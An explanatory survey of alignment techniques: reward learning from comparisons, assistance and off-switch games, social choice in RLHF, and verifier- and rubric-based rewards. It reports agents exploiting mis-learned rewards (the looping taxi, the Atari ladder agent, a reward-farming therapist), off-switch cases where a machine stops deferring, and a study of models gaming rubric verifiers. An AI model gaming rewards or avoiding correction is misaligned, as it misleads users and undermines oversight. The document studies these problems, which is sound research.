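|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a booking | 0 | 0 |
| Driving empty to the rider | −1 | 97.1 |
| Completing the trip | 100 | 99.0 |

The best policy picks up every rider. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step.

Suppose people compare short clips of the taxi. They will prefer a clip where it sets off towards a rider to one where it keeps waiting, because they know a trip will follow. The standard method assumes they judged only what happened in the clip, so it assigns reward to the empty drive itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state in this way, and the data are unlimited, the learned reward matches the value column, apart from a constant.

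Driving empty then earns 97.1 points at every step, while a full cycle averages 1.9. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to drive empty forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

A much smaller error has the same effect. If the reward is correct except that driving empty earns 5 points, driving empty forever beats the full cycle, which averages 1.03. Any reward above about 0.99 for driving empty is enough, and so is a mixture of roughly 98% true reward and 2% value.

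This happened in 2018 when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. It repeatedly gets patients to delay washing for a minute, which earns reward each time, but never builds up to the longer delays that would cure them.

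The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever a goal is hard to reach repeatedly but a means to it is easy to repeat. The problem is probably more serious for systems that act over many steps, since a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt cannot get stuck in a loop.

A designer can avoid this problem in principle by assuming that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in, and learning both from their choices. Van Roy presents this method but doesn't report how well it works. Engineers who write the reward themselves can use a result that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999, and reward changes in value instead of value itself. The taxi would then earn 97.1 points once for setting off and nothing for continuing to drive empty. If it returned to the rank, it would lose what it had gained.

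### Assistance games

The methods above end with an estimated reward, which the system then optimises as if it were correct. In an assistance game, the machine stays uncertain about the objective and keeps learning while it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game in which a person and a machine receive the same reward:

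$$R(s,\,a^{H},\,a^{R};\,\theta)$$

Here s is the state, a^H and a^R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only she knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as she acts. Its goal is always to get her what she wants. If it learns that she wants coffee, it fetches coffee for her rather than seeking coffee for itself.

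Because the person and the machine share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the machine. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two office supplies, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips. A machine that assumed she was simply being efficient would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she never gives up reward in this way.

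The machine also has a reason to let the rider stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person's decision. For example, a travel assistant that could rebook a trip might estimate a 60% chance that this would gain the rider 10 points and a 40% chance that it would lose her 8.

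$$\text{act: } 0.6\times10-0.4\times8=2.8 \qquad \text{switch off: } 0 \qquad \text{wait: } 0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$$

Waiting is 3.2 points better than acting, because she will block the change whenever it would hurt her. The paper proves that waiting is never worse if the person decides rationally, and strictly better if the action might be either good or bad.

### Computing an assistance game

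Assistance games are hard to solve because the person's actions depend on how the machine will interpret them, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses them. The 2016 paper reduces the game to a partly hidden decision problem with a single planner, but at each step the planner has to choose a rule giving the person's action for every possible θ. With five actions and ten values of θ, there are nearly ten million such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows θ.

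Most work still used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) moved to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues say in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) that this approach performed well in experiments but left open how to guarantee good results.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide a guarantee for games that repeat many times. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies, but their algorithms avoid searching through them all. Over time, the players earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would give fast randomised algorithms for a wide range of hard search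 problems. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a learning algorithm and her preferences don't change in response to what the assistant does.

Other researchers look for games with an easier structure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a machine can solve exactly because one action is enough to reveal the person's goal. In the paper's example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and may be building a low shape or a tall one. The low shape needs the next block at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

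Suppose the person wants the low shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 25%. She puts a block at the side. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone building the low shape would always make this move and someone building the tall one would make it half the time, so the probability rises only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%. The robot then puts a block on top and spoils the shape. With their method, the robot also considers that someone who wanted the tall shape could have made this clear by building upwards, so it concludes from the block at the side that she wants the low one.

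Researchers can also simplify the game by fixing a model of the person in advance. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does this for language-model agents that decide when to ask a user for clarification. In its tests, the agent's model of the user is deliberately different from the simulated user.

### When the incentive to defer disappears

The travel assistant gained from waiting because the rider always decided correctly. If she is right with probability q, whether the change is good or bad, waiting is worth 6q − 3.2(1 − q), which beats acting only if q is above about 65%. The more certain the assistant is, the more reliable she has to be for waiting to be better. If it is 99% sure that the change is good, acting is worth 9.82 and waiting for a perfect decision is worth 9.90. Acting is then better if she errs 1% of the time, or if interrupting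 her loses 0.1 points.

If the machine is completely certain, any chance of a relevant human error removes its incentive to leave its off switch alone. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people make errors, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a machine with too much uncertainty will ask so often that it is no longer useful.

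Deference can also fail with a perfectly rational person, if the machine knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

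| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes acts without asking her. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best policy defer less.

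An assistance game also needs a model of how people choose, and a wrong model can make the assistant almost certain of something false. Suppose a rider has no preference between fast and smooth trips but picks whichever the app lists first 60% of the time, and the app always lists fast trips first. The assistant's model gives a rider who prefers fast trips a 60% chance of choosing one, and a rider who prefers smooth trips a 40% chance. If the assistant starts with even odds and sees her choose 60 fast trips in 100, the odds that she prefers fast trips rise to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, which leaves it almost no reason to ask her.

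## Combining the preferences of many people

Even if a taxi company knew every rider's utility function, it would still have to decide how its cars should drive, because riders disagree with one another and with the people crossing the road. The usual answer is to add up everyone's utilities. The best-known defence of this approach is the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem.

### Harsanyi's theorem

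Suppose each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four utility axioms, so that person i has a utility function u_i. Suppose the group's ranking, which the designer will act on, satisfies them too, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. Harsanyi added one condition, Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. He proved that, apart from a constant, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum:

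$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \cdots + w_nu_n$$

Pareto indifference means that the group's utility for a lottery can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages every number on that list. Because the group's preferences satisfy the axioms, the toss also averages the group's utility, so the group's utility must be a linear function of people's expected utilities. Pareto indifference still allows negative weights in that function. To exclude them, the group must also prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

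The theorem doesn't provide the weights, and they mean nothing until someone puts people's utilities on a common scale. Suppose Ana and Ben share a taxi. Ana assigns a utility of 1 to the quiet route and 0 to the fast route, and Ben does the reverse. With equal weights, the routes tie. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten doesn't change any of his preferences, but it makes the fast route win. The designer has to judge how much Ben's gain matters compared with Ana's loss, and can't learn this from the choices that either of them makes alone.

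The group's ranking also has to satisfy independence. The dispatcher who wanted to toss a coin between two stranded passengers would reject that condition because of fairness.

Alignment researchers use Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding utilities. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite it as a reason to consider only weighted sums. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) calls such aggregation "justified under widely accepted axioms", but says in a footnote that its own utilities are for outcomes that are certain, not for lotteries. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, while those in RLHF come from how consistently people pick one answer over another, so the theorem doesn't show that RLHF utilities can be added up.

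### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He required a rule to work for any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and transitive group ranking, follow unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of options using only how each person orders that pair. He proved that the only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences.

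A designer who knows how strongly people feel, on a common scale, can avoid a dictatorship by adding up their utilities. Adding utilities violates the condition about pairs, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If Ben comes to need the fast route more urgently, the sum can switch to favoring it even though both passengers still rank the routes as before. The common scale is essential because, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970, Arrow's result still holds if we know each person's utility function but can't compare one person's with another's.

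### How one reward model acts as a voting rule

RLHF usually pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model to them. The result is close to a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, in which an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z. Assume that the data are unlimited and that each answer can have any reward. At the best fit, a small change in any one reward no longer improves the fit, which means that for every answer y

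$$\operatorname*{average}_{z}\;\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \operatorname*{average}_{z}\;P(y\succ z)$$

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve that turns a reward gap into a choice rate. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, its average share of wins against the answers in the data. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda score always gets the higher reward.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

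| | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these fifteen comparisons gives red a reward of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. Further training can magnify this error. If the starting model outputs each colour equally often and the KL penalty has weight 1, the trained model outputs red 51% of the time and blue 38%. With a weight of 0.1, it outputs red about 95% of the time.

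Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. The result therefore depends on which other answers the raters saw. Halpern and colleagues point out that this matters for language models because they can produce many paraphrases of one answer, and adding near-copies can change the rewards of the other answers. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone then has to define how similar two answers are.

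How engineers prepare the data can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. This results in a different voting method, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. Blue wins two, red wins one and green wins none, so blue would now get the highest reward. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers adopt voting rules in this way, most often Borda's, even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

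Real reward models can also do worse than Borda's rule. Because they have to score unseen answers, they can't set each reward separately. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward linear in fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

Red may be the better choice, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues find its victory counterintuitive. Suppose the three blue supporters value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0, and the other two people value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. Red's average is 0.94 and blue's is 0.60. If the three blue supporters instead value red at 0.1, red's average falls to 0.46 and blue is better. Each person ranks the colours the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from the rankings which colour has the higher average.

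### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing Borda's rule with a maximal lottery, which gives each answer a probability. If we draw one answer from the maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, people prefer the first at least as often as the second. Blue beats both other colours, so here the maximal lottery gives blue a probability of 1.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks red, blue, green, another ranks green, red, blue, and a third ranks blue, green, red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. Borda's rule gives every colour three points. Small accidents in training would probably push an RLHF model towards one of them. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third.

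Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a chatbot. Engineers train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the chatbot against rival policies, often earlier versions of itself. They aim for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time against any other policy. As in RLHF, a KL penalty usually keeps the chatbot near the starting model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning and its variants approximate maximal lotteries.

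### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a method can lose because it learns only from comparisons. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and define a method's distortion as the largest value that this ratio can take in any population, given unlimited data:

$$\frac{\text{highest average utility of any allowed policy}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

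A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half of what was possible.

The bounds depend on β, which measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. If β is 0, people choose at random. If β is 4.6, they pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time.

More reliable choices make the worst case worse, because they show less about how strongly people feel. When β is small, the chance of choosing an answer rises almost in proportion to its advantage, so the vote shares reflect intensity. When β is 10, people choose an answer that is better by 0.5 about 99.3% of the time and one that is better by 1 about 99.995% of the time, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart from vote shares.

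An invented example based on the proof shows the effect. A taxi company is choosing one of many designs for its whole fleet, and only design A has a wheelchair ramp. For the 19% of riders who use wheelchairs, A is worth 1 and every other design is worth 0. For the other 81%, A is worth 0 and every other design is worth 0.1. With β at 4.6, wheelchair users choose A in 99% of comparisons and other riders choose it in 39%, so A wins about half overall. The other designs also win half of their comparisons with one another. If each rider compares only one pair, the company can't tell A from the other designs using the results, even though A's average utility is 0.19 and each other design's is 0.08.

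No method can rule out this kind of loss from one comparison per person, and methods differ in how much they add to it. For large β, the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove are roughly these:

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least β, at most of order β² | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

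Nash learning has the best possible guarantee on average utility. Its policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, and a policy with a much lower average couldn't win that often. At β = 4.6 the exact bound is 2.34, so Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best possible average, while RLHF without a KL limit is guaranteed 18%.

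### How a KL limit can make RLHF much worse

In the proof of the exponential bound, the raters mostly see answers that the starting model almost never gives. Suppose an excellent answer, C, appears in nearly every comparison. Most people value C at 1, answer A at 1/β and answer B at 0. A small minority values B at 1 and A and C at 0. A and B usually lose to C, and their rewards depend almost entirely on how often they beat it. A few votes from the minority are enough to give B a higher reward than A.

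This does no harm if the chatbot can give answer C. But if the starting model almost never gives C, the KL limit stops training from making C common, and the chatbot gives B rather than A. At β = 4.6, a minority of 4% is enough to cause this, even though A's average utility is about five times B's. At β = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough, and A's average is about 500 times B's.

The proof relies on a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the two match. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argued in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the mismatch causes the exponential loss, and they called RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

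Their result applies to a version of RLHF that clips rewards to fixed limits, and it assumes that each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model. Let B now stand for a bound on the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model. For KL penalties in a range they call representative, the distortion is of order β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two frequencies are equal for every answer, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. For a lay audience, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

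The two results are compatible, and their practical importance depends on how large the mismatch usually is. If the distortion were exactly β × B, a distortion of 500 at β = 10 would require B = 50, so some answer would have to be e⁵⁰ times as common in one source as in the other. Long answers can produce ratios close to this because an answer's probability is the product of its word probabilities. If two models differ by 10% on each of 500 words, their probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about e⁴⁸. Engineers can reduce the mismatch by having people compare answers from the model they are about to train, instead of reusing comparisons of other models' answers.

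### Whom each rule protects

The taxi fleet shows how the rules differ. Suppose the company can now mix designs and riders get a car at random, and that slightly fewer people use wheelchairs, so that A narrowly loses every comparison. The results are then approximately:

| Rule | Riders who get design A | Wheelchair users' average | Other riders' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | All | 1 | 0 |
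| Maximal lottery | None | 0 | 0.1 |
| Maximin | 9% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Separate choices for each group | Wheelchair users only | 1 | 0.1 |

Maximising average utility favours people with a lot to gain, even when this makes others worse off. A maximal lottery instead gives weight to the majority in each comparison, however weak its members' preferences, so if 51% slightly prefer one answer and 49% strongly prefer the other, it always selects the first.

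Maximin, applied to people instead of values, protects whoever is worst off on the chosen scale. In this example, it gives wheelchair users a ramp on only one trip in eleven, because providing it more often would leave the other riders worse off than them on that scale. Few people would call that fair, and the result depends entirely on how the designer compared the two groups' utilities. A less extreme rule maximises total utility while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive rules of this kind, with maximin as a special case, for people whose utilities are linear in known features.

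Rules that favour equality also need more data. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but two are enough under mild conditions.

The last row of the table is possible only if the company can treat groups differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a way to do this when the groups each user belongs to are known. Training a separate policy for each group fails when groups overlap, because a user in two groups can receive only one policy. Training one for every combination of ten groups could take about a thousand policies. The paper's algorithm instead keeps one set of probabilities per group, mixes those of the groups each user belongs to, and learns from one comparison per user. With enough data,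 it meets the best possible distortion bound for every named group at once. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person and used other people's ratings to measure the outcome. In the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning left some groups worse off than chance, even though it raised the average for the whole population. The study was exploratory, and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings.

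A group gets this protection only if someone names the group in advance, and a minority within a named group can still lose out. The method also can't help when one decision affects everybody. A taxi service can send cars with ramps to the riders who need them, but a taxi can't pass a crowd of pedestrians at a different speed for each person.

### Average utility as a yardstick

Distortion measures what a method loses relative to the highest average utility, so using it involves a moral choice about what to maximise. Gölz and colleagues call a high average necessary but not sufficient for aligning a system with a varied population. Someone who favours maximin would deny that it is necessary, since the maximin fleet averages 0.09 when 0.19 is possible. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but Nash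 welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, favours the first.

The average is convenient for proofs because the average utility of a mixture of two answers is the same mixture of their average utilities, and a linear bound on each person's choice rate becomes a bound on the whole population's. Both the upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit and the bound for Nash learning rely on this. The proofs also assume that everyone has the same utility scale, from 0 to 1, and the same β, which fixes the comparison between people that Harsanyi left open. If two raters care equally about an answer but one reads carefully and the other hurries, the careful one chooses more consistently, and a model with a single β represents that consistency as a stronger preference.

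A choice with a perfect distortion score can also impose a serious loss on some people. If only 2% of riders used wheelchairs, a fleet without any ramps would have an average utility of 0.098, compared with 0.02 for a fleet of design A. The fleet without ramps would have a distortion of exactly 1, even though wheelchair users would never get a taxi they could board.

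## Rewarding what can be checked: verifiers, rubrics and written principles

People can disagree about how fast a taxi should go, but 17 × 24 has only one correct answer. When a question has an answer that can be checked, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks it. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails.

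### A reward of 0 or 1

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and the program marks every one. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

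Mathematics and code suit this method because many problems come with a known answer or a set of tests. A program can mark millions of attempts to the same standard, with no bias towards longer ones. Early work on RLVR therefore concentrated on these two subjects.

Even there, the check can be wrong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares answers as text. If the answer key has (6 − e²)/6e², the checker rejects 1/e² − 1/6, which is the same number. The paper's experiments also include programming exercises with three tests each, and a program that passes all three may still fail on another input.

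The answer key can also be wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 600 examples from a popular set of questions paired with database queries and corrected 372 of them.

A reward of 0 or 1 also depends only on the result, so a clear solution and a muddled one both earn 1 if they reach the right answer.

### Scoring a medical answer with a rubric

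Most medical questions don't have a single answer that a program can match. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each question its own rubric instead. Criterion j has a weight w_j, and a language model marks it as met (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0). The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With a single criterion, this is the 0-or-1 reward again.

One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table scores two invented answers against a shortened version of the rubric. The "full dose" answer lists the patient's weight and blood values, calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. The "safe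 dose" answer says only to give about 150 mEq over the first four hours.

| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 | No | No |
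| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | | **7** | **5** |

The positive weights add up to 22. Dividing each answer's total by this sum, as the medical benchmark HealthBench does, gives 0.32 for the full dose and 0.23 for the safe one. The answer that recommends more than five times the reference dose gets the higher reward because, in a weighted sum, points for knowing the formula can offset the overdose.

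Some designers add a gate to prevent this. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the whole score to 0 if an answer clearly fails an essential criterion. The bicarbonate rubric marks both the formula and the dose as essential, so both answers would get 0. *V-Rubrics* (2026) instead treats a confirmed pitfall, such as the last row of the table, as a veto. The answer with the full dose would then get 0, and the one with the safe dose would keep its 0.23. This is a better result, but the veto only works if someone thought of the pitfall beforehand.

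Yu and colleagues also use programs to check individual criteria where they can. For example, if an answer about a picture has to state a time, a language model extracts that time without seeing the correct time, and a program compares the two. With three sets of training data, their method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than ordinary RLVR on average across 15 benchmarks of questions about images.

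Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write rubrics from reference answers, then used them to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It scored 35.9% on HealthBench, compared with 23.9% when the verifier simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. In both cases the verifier read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up weights with the formula above. In a further test, removing the labels for each criterion's importance didn't lower the score. The benefit seems to come mainly from telling the verifier what to look for, and much less from the exact weights.

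### The Scale AI experiment

A rising rubric score can mean that the answers are getting better or that the model is learning what the verifier will accept. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tried to separate these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

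Three frontier models that had no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same rubrics. Their grades matched those of medical and science experts about as closely as human experts' grades match one another.

Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

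| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

The share of false credits can rise even if their number doesn't. If a model gains 61 genuine credits and 39 false ones early in training, and 21 genuine and 39 false ones later, the share rises from 39% to 65%. HealthBench scores provide separate evidence that the weak verifier eventually did harm. The medical model trained with it improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while its reward from the verifier kept rising. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.316. The problem persisted in larger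 models. When the team repeated the weak medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits rose by about 25 points each time.

The verifiers made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited things the answer only implied, or accepted statements that were on the right topic but didn't make the specific point required. A verifier making the first mistake might credit the full-dose answer for showing the steps to 780 mEq, even though that criterion also requires the lower dose, which would raise the answer's score from 0.32 to 0.45. The strong verifier made only about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

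Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper sign that training should stop. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers dropped without the rubric. In all four runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

### When the verifier is right and the rubric is incomplete

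A better verifier can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong verifier and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics:

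| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As a model met more of the "include this" criteria, its answers contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed.

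The judges who worked without rubrics were not entirely neutral either. Their instructions listed conciseness as one of the qualities to rate, defined factual correctness by the number of errors, and required them to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from different descriptions of a good answer. Still, extra true claims don't much help a patient who also reads five false ones, and the fall in relevance doesn't depend on counting errors. The effect was smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

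Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the decline.

### Are cheap verifiers good enough?

In September 2026, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reported that training is robust to erroneous rewards, which seems to contradict the Scale AI results. Plesner and colleagues found that the verifier that agrees most with frontier judges doesn't always train the best model. For example, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the judges more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.37 on HealthBench, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46.

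Some verifiers failed badly. LFM2 24B's verdicts were close to chance, and when a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on them, its average answer shrank from 808 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about one.

The two studies mostly don't conflict. The HealthBench runs in the cheap-verifier study ended at step 99. At step 100 of the Scale AI experiment, the model trained with the weak verifier scored 0.255 on HealthBench, and the one trained with the strong verifier scored 0.266. By step 450 the gap had grown from about 0.01 to nearly 0.04. Both studies used roughly 120 to 130 questions per step, so if the Scale AI team had stopped at step 100, it might also have concluded that a cheap verifier was good enough.

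The studies also measured success differently. Plesner and colleagues scored the trained models only against rubrics, so they couldn't have detected a loss of quality that the rubrics didn't measure. They didn't test specifically for reward hacking, but answers to legal and financial questions grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and they couldn't tell whether the extra text was useful. Their result supports using a cheap, reasonably accurate verifier for a short training run, but it doesn't show that a high rubric score means a good answer.

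The type of error matters as well as how often it occurs. In their earlier coding study, Plesner and colleagues sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. If this happens at random with probability p, training pushes the model the right way with probability 1 − p and the wrong way with probability p, so the average push is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}'] = (1-2p)\,\hat{A}$$

At an error rate of p = 0.2, training still pushes the model in the right direction, with 60% of the original strength. In experiments, an average score of 0.89 fell by less than 0.01 at error rates of up to 20% and by 0.02 at 30%. With only a few runs per setting, larger losses are possible. The score dropped sharply at 40%.

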